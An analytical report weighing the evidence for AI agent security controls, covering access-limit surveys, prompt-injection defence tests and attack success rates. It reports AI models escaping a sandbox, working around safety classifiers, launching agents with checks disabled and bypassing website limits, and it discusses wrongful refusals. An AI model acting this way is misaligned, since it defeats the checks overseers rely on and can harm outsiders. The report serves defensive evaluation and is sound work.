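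Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen credential. Many AI systems use static credentials, such as passwords or API keys that work until someone revokes them. A short-lived credential expires by itself, perhaps after an hour. If an agent writes its key into a log file and an intruder finds it two days later, a static key will still work, but a one-hour key will have expired. Expiry does not help against an attacker who controls the agent through hidden instructions, because the agent will keep renewing its own credentials.

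Approval rules can cover an agent's individual actions or the decision to deploy an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents obtain explicit authorisation when they need more access, instead of inheriting broad permissions at deployment. Approval works only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with a request, and a person who approves 200 routine requests a day may well approve a harmful one that looks like the rest.

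| Event | Least privilege | Short-lived credentials | Approval gate on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database that its task did not involve | Prevents it | No effect | Prevents it if the reviewer refuses |
| An intruder finds an agent's key in an old log file | Limits what the key can reach | Prevents its use once the key has expired | No effect if the intruder uses the key directly |
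| Hidden instructions make a billing agent send invoices to a stranger | Prevents it only if the recipients are restricted | No effect | Prevents it if the reviewer notices the address |
| An agent applies a wrong setting to a system that it manages | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if the reviewer spots the error |
| An employee pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot | No effect | No effect | No effect |

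Respondents to Teleport's survey worried most about wrong settings. Least privilege cannot prevent these errors, because an agent that manages a system needs permission to change it.

Limits on individual agents can also fail to prevent what several agents can do together, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines. Suppose one agent can read salaries but not send email, and another can send email but not read salaries. If the first can pass text to the second, together they can leak the salaries.

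Calculating permissions from the task also gives attackers a new target. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader access than the user intended. The paper adds that access limits should be judged by how often they block legitimate work and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they prevent, but that researchers have no agreed criteria for this.

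An agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable the model becomes, but we cannot infer from this how many incidents depend on excess access.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which three in four organisations had an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter of respondents reported each of three problems: an agent connecting to a system without security approval, reaching data it should not have seen, or starting an action that nobody had approved. Because these groups may overlap, the survey gives only a wide range for their combined share of the organisations with an issue or warning sign, from about a third to all of them.

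### Teleport's 76 and 17 per cent

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) found that 76 per cent of organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17 per cent of those that gave AI only the access its task required. The survey consisted of 205 telephone interviews in December 2025, all with respondents in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* (2026).

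Teleport does not publish the size of either group. But if the two groups make up the whole sample, the overall figure of 59 per cent determines the share with over-privileged AI:

share over-privileged = (59 − 17) ÷ (76 − 17) = 0.71

That gives about 146 organisations with over-privileged AI and 59 with least privilege.

| | Incident, confirmed or suspected | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
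| Over-privileged AI | 111 | 35 | 146 |
| Least privilege | 10 | 49 | 59 |

The risk ratio is 4.5. If the sample were random, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2.5 to 8. The interval is wide mainly because only ten organisations in the least-privilege group, or 17 per cent, had an incident. If five more had had one, the ratio would fall to 3.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A single ordinary confounder is also unlikely to explain it, since the E-value is about 8.4, or 4.5 for the lower end of the interval.

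The other factors that Teleport measured had much weaker links to incidents. One of the largest differences was between industries, with incidents at 84 per cent of financial firms and 36 per cent of media and entertainment companies, a ratio of 2.3. Even if a factor that strong were present at every organisation with over-privileged AI and at none of the others, it would reduce the risk ratio only from 4.5 to about 1.9. Several such factors together could reduce it further. For instance, companies that rely heavily on agents may also have larger networks and be in more of a hurry to deploy new tools.

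The E-value does not cover errors in how respondents reported incidents or access, and these could matter more than confounding. In the whole sample, 35 per cent of organisations had a confirmed incident, while 24 per cent only suspected one. Broad access may itself make organisations more likely to suspect an incident, because a company cannot easily rule out its AI as the cause of a system failure if the AI could change almost anything. Teleport does not publish how suspected incidents were split by level of access, but if all 49 or so were at organisations with over-privileged AI, the confirmed rates would be 42 and 17 per cent, and the risk ratio would fall to 2.5.

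Hindsight could have a similar effect. Respondents described their AI's access after any incident, and a manager whose agent has just caused an outage is more likely to decide that it had too much access. Suppose 20 of the 111 affected organisations in the over-privileged group would have called their AI's access appropriate before the incident. Moving them to the other group would change the rates to 72 and 38 per cent, a ratio of 1.9.

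Some organisations may have restricted their AI because of an incident, which would bias the result in the opposite direction. If five of the ten cases in the least-privilege group did so, moving them back to their original group would raise the ratio to 8.3. The survey does not record when each organisation set its limits, so it cannot show which error is larger.

It is also doubtful that the 59 organisations had least privilege. Teleport probably formed the groups by asking whether the AI had more access than a human in the same role, since 70 per cent said it did and the estimated share with over-privileged AI is 71 per cent. But an agent with the same access as a human accountant may still have far more than it needs to process one invoice. The 70 per cent is made up of 51 per cent whose AI had slightly more access than a human and 19 per cent whose AI had significantly more. A higher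 incident rate in the second group would strengthen the case for an effect, but Teleport gives only the combined rate.

Measurements of real systems suggest that very few organisations achieve least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. By such a strict standard, nearly all of Teleport's respondents would probably count as over-privileged, and the survey would be comparing organisations with different amounts of excess access.

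Tenable (2026), which sells tools for finding security weaknesses, scanned cloud systems and found that 18 per cent of organisations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on. This is much lower than Teleport's 70 per cent but does not contradict it, because Tenable counted only one kind of excess access at one cloud provider.

The survey also found an incident rate of 67 per cent among organisations that relied heavily on static credentials, against 47 per cent among those that did not. The risk ratio is 1.4 and the E-value is 2.2, so a fairly modest confounder could explain the difference. Teleport argues that static credentials are a cause of over-privileged AI. If so, the two comparisons partly measure the same thing, and a buyer should not add them together.

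Teleport, which sells access-control software, presents the correlation as an effect in its marketing. Pitts (2026) writes in *2026 Research*, a post on the company's blog, that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". The survey report similarly refers to 4.5 times fewer incidents, but the figures measure the prevalence of incidents, not their number. Teleport also describes access as the most predictive factor it found, but in so small a sample, chance has probably inflated the largest of several differences.

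Excess access probably raises the risk of an incident, because the mechanism is sound and the gap is large. But the 4.5-fold difference is a poor estimate of how much, and a company that restricts its agents should not expect its chance of an incident to fall by nearly 80 per cent.

### Why confident organisations reported more incidents

Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the rest. About 137 of the 205 organisations were confident, and the overall incident rate was 59 per cent. Teleport suggests in its press release that confidence "may be making things worse".

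Few people would advise a company to reduce its risk by becoming less confident, even though only a fairly strong confounder could explain away the difference in risk between more and less confident companies (the E-value is about 3.8). That comparison has the same design as the one between over-privileged and least-privilege AI.

Exposure could plausibly explain the survey's result. Pitts suggests that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex agent workflows that they have not yet secured. Suppose 80 per cent of heavy AI users and 20 per cent of light users have an incident, regardless of confidence. The survey's result would follow if heavy users made up 87 per cent of the confident organisations and 22 per cent of the others. That difference is large, but heavy AI use may well make organisations more confident.

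Confident organisations might also be better at detecting incidents, though their confidence may exceed what they can check. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84 per cent of respondents said they could see how AI systems accessed data and other systems, but only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent took. A third possibility is that some companies became confident because they had already been through an incident and fixed its cause.

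The Infosys Knowledge Institute also found, in a survey of large companies, that those with more than 25 people working on responsible AI, meaning the safe and ethical use of AI, had 16 per cent higher losses from AI incidents than those with smaller teams. Infosys points out that companies with larger teams run more AI projects and are better at detecting and tracking problems, so it does not blame the teams for the higher losses.

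If exposure explains the link with confidence, it may also explain part of the link with access, because companies that use agents for more kinds of work have more reason to give them broad permissions. Teleport could test this with the answers it already has by comparing the two access groups separately among confident and less confident organisations. Comparing organisations that run similar numbers of agents would be a better test.

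### IBM's 92 per cent

IBM reports that 92 per cent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, compared with 97 per cent in its 2025 edition. Both figures seem to be strong evidence for access controls, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes IBM's researchers calling the outcome "predictable".

The 92 per cent of organisations with an AI incident that lacked the controls is not, on its own, evidence that the controls work, because it leaves out organisations without an incident. If 92 per cent of those also lacked the controls, organisations with and without them would be equally likely to have an incident, and if 98 per cent lacked them, organisations with the controls would be more likely to have one.

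In IBM's 2026 study, 40 per cent of all 602 organisations used access controls on AI models and data, a figure that could fill the gap. The following table combines it with the 21 per cent that had an AI incident.

| | AI incident | No AI incident | Total | Share with an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 | 4% |
| Lacked them | 116 | 245 | 361 | 32% |
| All | 126 | 476 | 602 | 21% |

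Organisations without controls appear to have almost eight times the risk of those with them, a larger difference than in Teleport's results. But the table is only illustrative, because it rests on the assumption that IBM's two questions measure the same thing.

The 40 per cent covers organisations that applied any access controls to AI models and data, and some of them presumably had controls that IBM would not call proper. According to ComplexDiscovery, "proper" controls include multi-factor authentication and role-based access, which ties permissions to a person's job. If only 20 per cent of all organisations had proper controls, the incident rates would be 8 per cent with them and 24 per cent without. If only 8 per cent had them, both rates would be 21 per cent, which would show no benefit.

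The word "proper" also makes hindsight bias likely. An organisation whose AI has been breached has reason to conclude that its controls were inadequate, while one with identical controls and no breach may consider them adequate. Asking both organisations to list their controls would allow a fairer comparison.

The study also covers only breached organisations, which could make ineffective controls look effective. Suppose 1,000 organisations have AI access controls and 1,000 do not, and 20 in each group have an AI breach, so the controls have no effect. If the organisations with controls are larger, they might have 180 other breaches, compared with 80 in the other group. A study of breached organisations would then find AI involved in 10 per cent of cases with controls (20 of 200) and 20 per cent without (20 of 100), so the controls would seem to halve the risk.

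Some errors could hide a benefit of access controls, such as including organisations that do not use AI. These organisations have no AI access controls and cannot have a breach of their own AI models, so they lower the incident rate in the group without controls.

IBM's cost figures are also inconclusive. In 2026, identity and access management, which covers logins and permissions for all of a company's systems, was associated with breach costs $225,622 below the average. This was the second-largest reduction among the factors IBM published, according to ComplexDiscovery. A year earlier, the same control ranked eleventh of 21, at $189,838. The two amounts differ little, so the higher ranking is weak evidence that access controls became more valuable.

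### Infosys's "leaders"

Governance is broader than access control and includes the policies, approvals, training and audits through which a company decides how to use AI. Infosys, which sells consulting on responsible AI, says in *As Agentic AI Gains Traction, 86% of Enterprises Anticipate Heightened Risks* (2025) that "leaders" in responsible AI had 39 per cent lower financial losses from AI incidents.

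Fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,502 respondents were leaders, or 25 companies according to the full report from the Infosys Knowledge Institute. The comparison of losses uses only 1,029 of the respondents, so it includes about 17 leaders if they were as common in that group as in the full sample.

The 39 per cent is a difference in incident cost per AI project, not in a company's total losses. Leaders lost an average of $10,700 per project and other companies $17,600. A company can lower its average cost per project by running more projects, even if its total losses stay the same. A $1 million loss averages about $17,600 per project over 57 projects, but about $10,700 over 93.

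A few unusual cases among the 17 companies could also account for the result. The gap would disappear if three leaders had lost $50,000 per project instead of the group's average. At that rate, a leader with 30 projects would lose $1.5 million.

Results for the middle category of companies make the finding harder to interpret. These "followers", about 15 per cent of the sample, met roughly three-quarters of Infosys's standards, yet lost the same $17,600 per project as the "beginners" who met only some. If losses fell steadily as governance improved, followers should have lost less than beginners. The benefits may appear only when a company meets nearly all the standards, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

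Respondents rated the severity of damage from incidents on a seven-point scale, and the averages were 3.9 for leaders, 4.0 for followers and 4.7 for beginners. The advertised 18 per cent reduction in severity is therefore the difference between leaders and beginners. This result is somewhat more credible than the one on cost because the similar scores for leaders and followers come from a larger group of companies. However, companies with mature governance may rate the same damage as less severe because they have better plans for dealing with it.

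Neither result is much evidence about security, since Infosys's loss figures leave out breaches. The benchmark also covers things like whether a company can explain its models' decisions and offsets their environmental impact, and "robust access controls" is one of seven safety measures in just one part of it. A company could not tell from the leaders' results whether restricting its agents would help.

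In an appendix, Infosys describes its findings as correlations with several possible explanations, but the press release implies causation by listing what leaders do better "to achieve these results".

### Policies and approvals

IBM's data show that formal AI governance is uncommon, but they don't measure how well it works. According to ComplexDiscovery, 32 per cent of the breached organisations in the 2026 study had an AI governance policy, down from 37 per cent in 2025. AI incidents rose from 13 to 21 per cent over the same period, which might suggest that weaker governance was the cause.

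The share of organisations with a policy fell too little to explain most of the rise in AI incidents. If policies prevented every incident, all of those in the 2025 study would have been at the 63 per cent of organisations without a policy, and about 21 per cent of that group would have had an incident. Applying the same rate to the 68 per cent without a policy in 2026 gives an overall figure of 14 per cent, only one point higher than in 2025.

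Approval before deployment may be rarer than published figures suggest. Security Management reports that 38 per cent of organisations required IT approval before deploying AI, down from 45 per cent. In IBM's 2025 report, the 45 per cent is a share of the organisations that had a governance policy, which makes it about 17 per cent of all those studied. If IBM calculated the 2026 figure of 38 per cent in the same way, the share of all organisations studied fell to about 12 per cent.

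The 2025 report also gives conflicting figures for how many organisations lacked AI governance. It states that 63 per cent had no AI governance policies, and elsewhere that 87 per cent had no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. The chart beside the 87 per cent figure shows that 32 per cent regularly audited their models, so at most 68 per cent of the organisations in that chart could have had no process at all.

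In Teleport's survey, 43 per cent of organisations had no formal governance controls for AI, comprising 21 per cent with no controls at all and 22 per cent with only informal guidelines. Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly treated the 43 and 21 per cent as separate groups and concluded that a majority lacked formal controls. Teleport does not publish incident rates by level of governance, although it has the survey responses needed to calculate them.

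Rules on individual AI actions seem to be loosening. Zorz reports that 70 per cent of surveyed organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations put off setting limits until they understand a new agent better, "but that day rarely comes". The survey reports looser approval and frequent security problems across the whole sample, so it does not show whether the organisations that removed approvals were the ones that had the problems.

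### Evidence from records and repeated surveys

The best source on whether a control came before an incident is DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), a British survey that covers cyber security in general. It is based on repeated interviews with the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities about their policies and incidents. The fifth round of interviews took place between June and August 2025.

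In that round, DSIT found that 82 per cent of businesses and 77 per cent of charities had experienced a cyber incident. When researchers compared organisations' answers over time, 54 per cent reported the same experience of incidents, or of incidents with consequences, at each point. Researchers need the changes reported by the other 46 per cent to test whether incidents become less common after an organisation adopts a policy. Because most organisations have some kind of incident every year, counting only the harmful ones would be more informative.

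Adding a few questions on AI access to a panel like this would avoid several of the problems with Teleport's survey. Researchers could record each organisation's access limits in one round and its incidents in the next, so an incident could not influence how respondents described their earlier controls. The accuracy of the answers would still depend on respondents knowing what their AI systems can access.

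Public incident records are less suitable. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examines AI incidents from 2020 to 2026, of which screening identified 1,123 as relevant to governance after deployment. One aim is to find out whether organisations with internal monitoring comply better with the rules. That may help regulators, but the sample contains only publicly visible failures, so, like IBM's 92 per cent, it cannot show how many organisations had the same monitoring and avoided an incident.

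Technical evaluations can show that an access limit is feasible, but not how often companies will configure it correctly or how often staff will override it because it blocks their work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes that software can set permissions for each task, but it also describes work that remains before companies can deploy such a system.

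Nobody appears to have published a study that compares audited access settings with later AI incidents. Such a study would not need to be very large. If 35 per cent of organisations with broad AI access had a confirmed incident during the study, and tight limits halved that risk, about 95 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably, or about 190 in total, slightly fewer than Teleport interviewed. Researchers would need dated permission records, which many access-control systems already keep, and a count of the agents each organisation runs. Companies such as Teleport are well placed to help because their customers already use software that controls and logs access.

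## Tests of defences built into AI systems

Developers build defences into AI systems to stop attackers from misleading an agent, whereas access limits restrict what an agent can do once it has been misled. These defences have better experimental evidence behind them than any other AI-specific control, because testers can run the same attacks with a defence switched on and off. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. Estimating the number of incidents from this rate requires further information that the tests do not provide.

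### How the defences work

A developer can train a model to ignore instructions planted in emails or web pages. The developer gives the model practice tasks that include such instructions and rewards it for completing the user's task without obeying them. This training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs from outside. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes two. The first, a "probe", inspects what a tool returns, such as the contents of a web page, and flags text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The second examines the action the model then proposes and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic combines the two in "auto mode", now the default in its programming tool Claude Code, so an attack has to get past both.

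Other defences try to separate trusted from untrusted text. Database software solved a similar problem by handling commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two of Microsoft's substitutes. "Spotlighting" sets untrusted text apart so that the model can recognise it. FIDES uses information flow control, tracking where each piece of information came from and restricting what it may influence. For example, if a rule forbids text from a web page to determine who receives a payment, the software enforces it however persuasive the page is. The protection therefore depends on correct labels and sensible rules rather than on the model's judgement. The same rule would also stop an agent from paying a genuine new supplier whose bank details appear only on a website.

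A sandbox limits the damage from a bad action but does not make the action less likely, and it works only if the model cannot get out. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners found that the model had used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the version released in November was less inclined to escape in controlled tests. A lower inclination to escape helps, but repairing the flaw also protects against any model that would try to use it.

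Human approval of risky actions also fails if the agent can go around it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with the checks disabled. Such cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses. At that upper limit, a million responses would include 100 such cases.

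### Attack success with and without a defence

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed results. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied an automated attacker called Shade for the tests of coding and "computer use", in which the model operates a screen as a person would. Anthropic built the browser test. The tests with Shade used the probes as the defence, and the browser test used auto mode. Every model in the table reasoned at length before answering.

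| Test and model | Attempts per scenario | Success without defence | Success with defence | Scenarios with at least one success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 → 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 200 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
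| Coding, stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 | 200 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 → 35 of 40 |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser, Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

In both coding tests, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. However, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes therefore greatly reduced the risk from a single attempt but did almost nothing to stop an attacker who could make 200.

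The probes' effectiveness also depends on the model. Against the stronger attacker, they cut successful attempts by 80 per cent for Opus 5 but only 19 per cent for Sonnet 5, so a buyer cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

The attacker's strength affected the results even more than the probes did. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Attack success against Fable 5.1 rose about sixfold, both with and without the probes. Opus 5 resisted the original attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but it resisted the stronger one less well.

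Anthropic considers these tests generous to the attacker, because real attackers do not know the exact deployment and risk being detected each time they try. However, the original version of the attacker had not practised against the models it was tested on. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the newer ones.

The absence of successful attacks in the browser test should be interpreted cautiously. Testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer ones. Nobody adapted them to auto mode. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet online, zero successes would be compatible with up to about 2.7 per cent of scenarios being vulnerable.

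### When one defence weakens another

Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 in the coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answers in its place when a classifier flags a request as a possible attempt to get help with a cyberattack. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of requests and accounted for all the successful attacks. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a failure.

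Those zeros may overstate how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks, since it received only the attacks that the classifier had not flagged, and these may have been weaker. But customers buy the whole system, including the fallback model, and counting the fallback's answers can change the results considerably. Digital Applied (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.41 per cent for Fable 5 from the June system card. The September card, which counts the fallback's answers, gives 2.42 per cent with probes. That is close to the 2.09 per cent that VentureBeat reports for Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on, as one would expect if Opus 4.8 was answering nearly everything.

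The fallback caused no such harm in a separate benchmark, where the success rate was about the same whichever model answered. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. A company that adds a second defence should test the two together, because their combined effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

Gray Swan built that separate benchmark with the British and American government institutes that test AI. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, across 37 scenarios. Single attempts succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result from another developer, at 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most other models fell between 24 and 53 per cent. These runs did not use Anthropic's probes, so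 the results mainly reflect the models' training.

Fixed test sets generally overstate protection against attackers who adapt, because a developer can train its model on known kinds of attack but an attacker can look for new ones. A version of this problem affects Gray Swan's benchmark, where models that the competitions targeted tend to score worse because people wrote the attacks with those models in mind. Anthropic leaves such models out of its comparison to make it fairer, but the remaining scores then measure resistance to attacks designed for other models.

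Scores also change when the benchmark changes. When Opus 5 launched, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. The September card lists 4.8 per cent for the same model. By then the comparison included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the fallback was on.

Outside researchers found the same weakness in defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden help from a model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and three Anthropic models, including Fable 5.1. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The paper reports that the models resisted most attacks, including almost all those that used a fixed disguise. Most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

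A score of zero may likewise reflect the limits of the test. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, but one reproducible success is enough to show that a model is not immune. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

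Defences have improved quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported on a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 in which an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. By September, an attacker with the same number of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 14 per cent. The scenarios and attackers may differ, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

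### What the defences cost in blocked work

An attack success rate means little without a measure of how much legitimate work the defence prevents, because a system that refused every request would have a rate of zero.

Anthropic measured how the safety instructions it adds on its claude.ai website affect both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to 5.3 per cent of harmful requests without the instructions, and to 0.5 per cent on the website. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from zero to 0.34 per cent. If users sent a million requests on such subjects, 1 per cent of them harmful, the instructions would prevent about 490 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 wrongful refusals, or seven for each harmful answer prevented. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm, since refusing a question about medicine usually does far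 less damage than a completed fraud.

The classifiers that guard against misuse have a different drawback, because they often send the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. At a company with 10,000 sessions a month, up to 500 might involve a weaker model. Anthropic expects fewer false alarms from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5 at launch, but more than from Opus 5, because it chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

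Developers can also trade off two kinds of error in training: refusing permitted tasks and completing malicious ones. When Anthropic tested its models as coding agents without extra safeguards, Opus 5 completed 99.7 per cent of permitted security tasks and refused 83.6 per cent of malicious ones. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, refused more of the malicious tasks (90.3 per cent) but completed fewer of the permitted ones (98.4 per cent).

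The prompt injection results show how many attacks the probes and auto mode stopped, but not how many harmless pages they flagged or how many legitimate actions they blocked. A buyer cannot tell whether the defences behind the perfect browser score would block one legitimate task in 10,000 or one in 20. Attacks are rare among the pages an agent reads, so even a low rate of false alarms could matter. For example, if a probe wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000 and an agent reads a million pages that include 100 attacks, the probe will raise about ten false alarms for every attack.

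### From a success rate to a number of incidents

An attack success rate is one of three quantities that determine how many incidents attackers cause:

expected incidents = attempts × success rate × chance that a success causes harm

This formula counts a successful manipulation as an incident only if it does harm. A company that counts every successful manipulation, as the definition used so far allows, can leave out the last term.

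Suppose a customer-service agent encounters 1,000 planted instructions a year, obeys 2 per cent of them, and causes harm in a quarter of those cases. That makes five incidents a year, and the company can reduce them by lowering any of the three figures.

| Change | Attempts | Success rate | Chance of harm | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2% | 25% | 5 |
| Add a classifier that stops 78% of successes | 1,000 | 0.44% | 25% | 1.1 |
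| Restrict what the agent can send or delete | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 1 |
| Stop it from reading most outside documents | 200 | 2% | 25% | 1 |

A test measures only the success rate of the attacks it includes. A company has to get the number of attempts from its own records, which will miss attempts that nobody noticed. The chance of harm depends on what the agent can reach. Two companies with the same model and the same score can therefore have very different numbers of incidents.

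Small success rates add up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7 per cent of single attempts succeeded against an older model. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. Some attacks and situations are much harder for the attacker than others, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard case and is likely to fail again.

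The coding test of Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern. With probes on, 2.05 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the roughly 164 successes were concentrated in 18 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, an attacker with 200 attempts at each would have succeeded in about 39. A developer that repaired those 18 scenarios would gain far more than the average rate suggests.

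Dependence can also make matters worse. An attacker who learns from failure has a better chance on the 50th attempt than on the first. And if 100 companies use the same model with the same defence, an attack that works on one may work on all of them. If each company has a 1 per cent risk, the expected number of incidents is one whether the companies are affected independently or all together, but a shared risk will usually cause no incidents and occasionally cause 100 at once.

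### Evidence from systems in use

The best evidence that a defence prevents incidents would be a comparison of the rate of successful attacks per use on working systems before and after its introduction. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for prompt injection. The available evidence consists of reviews of usage, alarm counts and searches by outsiders.

After a researcher shared examples of harmful answers attributed to Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. SecurityWeek reports that a wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. This evidence comes from real use, but Anthropic judged what counted as dangerous, its review could have missed bypasses that its methods don't detect, and there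 was no comparison period without the safeguards.

Alarm counts are even harder to interpret, because the figure of under 5 per cent of sessions combines attacks, borderline requests and harmless ones. If it doubled next year, the cause might be more active attackers, a more sensitive classifier, or customers asking about more sensitive subjects.

Outside testers can show how much effort it takes to break a defence. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks. It never obtained one from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it did with help from a second, weaker model. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report, produce similar evidence. How many flaws they uncover depends on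 the reward and on how many people look, so a rise in reports after a defence is launched would not show that it had failed.

Making auto mode the default in Claude Code gave Anthropic a chance to learn more about the setting's effects. A developer that switches users to a new setting in random order can compare confirmed attacks per million actions between users with and without it, provided that the developer searches both groups' records equally thoroughly. Counting the legitimate actions that each group had to repeat or abandon would provide the missing measure of disruption to legitimate work.

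### Removing exposure

Some controls remove the opportunity for an incident, so they need no estimate of the success rate. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026 after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. The cases included the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

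The UK's AI Security Institute has made a similar change. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time of the Mythos 5 exercise, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is. If the institute repeated the exercise in a properly sealed network, no runs would be expected to affect outsiders, even if the model behaved as before.

The main uncertainty is whether the connection is really off. A misconfigured test environment caused some of Anthropic's earlier incidents. An automatic check would catch that kind of error by trying to reach an outside address before each test and cancelling the test if the address is reachable.

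The suspension also covers only evaluations, but Anthropic found some of the problems in its staff's everyday use of Claude. While it is in place, developers can learn less about how a model treats real websites before customers start using it on them. Simulated websites can fill part of the gap, but they will lack some of the obstacles that led Claude to work around restrictions. Most businesses could not copy the measure in full, because an agent that books travel or compares suppliers is of little use offline. They could still restrict what an agent does online, for instance by letting it read public pages but not submit anything.

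If Anthropic reports fewer incidents per evaluation in 2027, the suspension alone could explain the fall. To find out whether better training also helped, Anthropic would have to compare how often old and new models attempt forbidden actions in the same sealed environment.

### Test scores as a basis for insurance prices

Insurers face the same gap between scores and incidents when they set prices. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use scores from performance tests as "quasi-actuarial" data, in place of the long record of past losses they normally rely on, because AI changes too fast for such a record to stay useful. They note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so losses from two years ago come from systems that hardly anyone still uses. A test can examine the system that the customer is about to deploy, and some cyber insurers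 already consider the results of simulated break-ins in a similar way.

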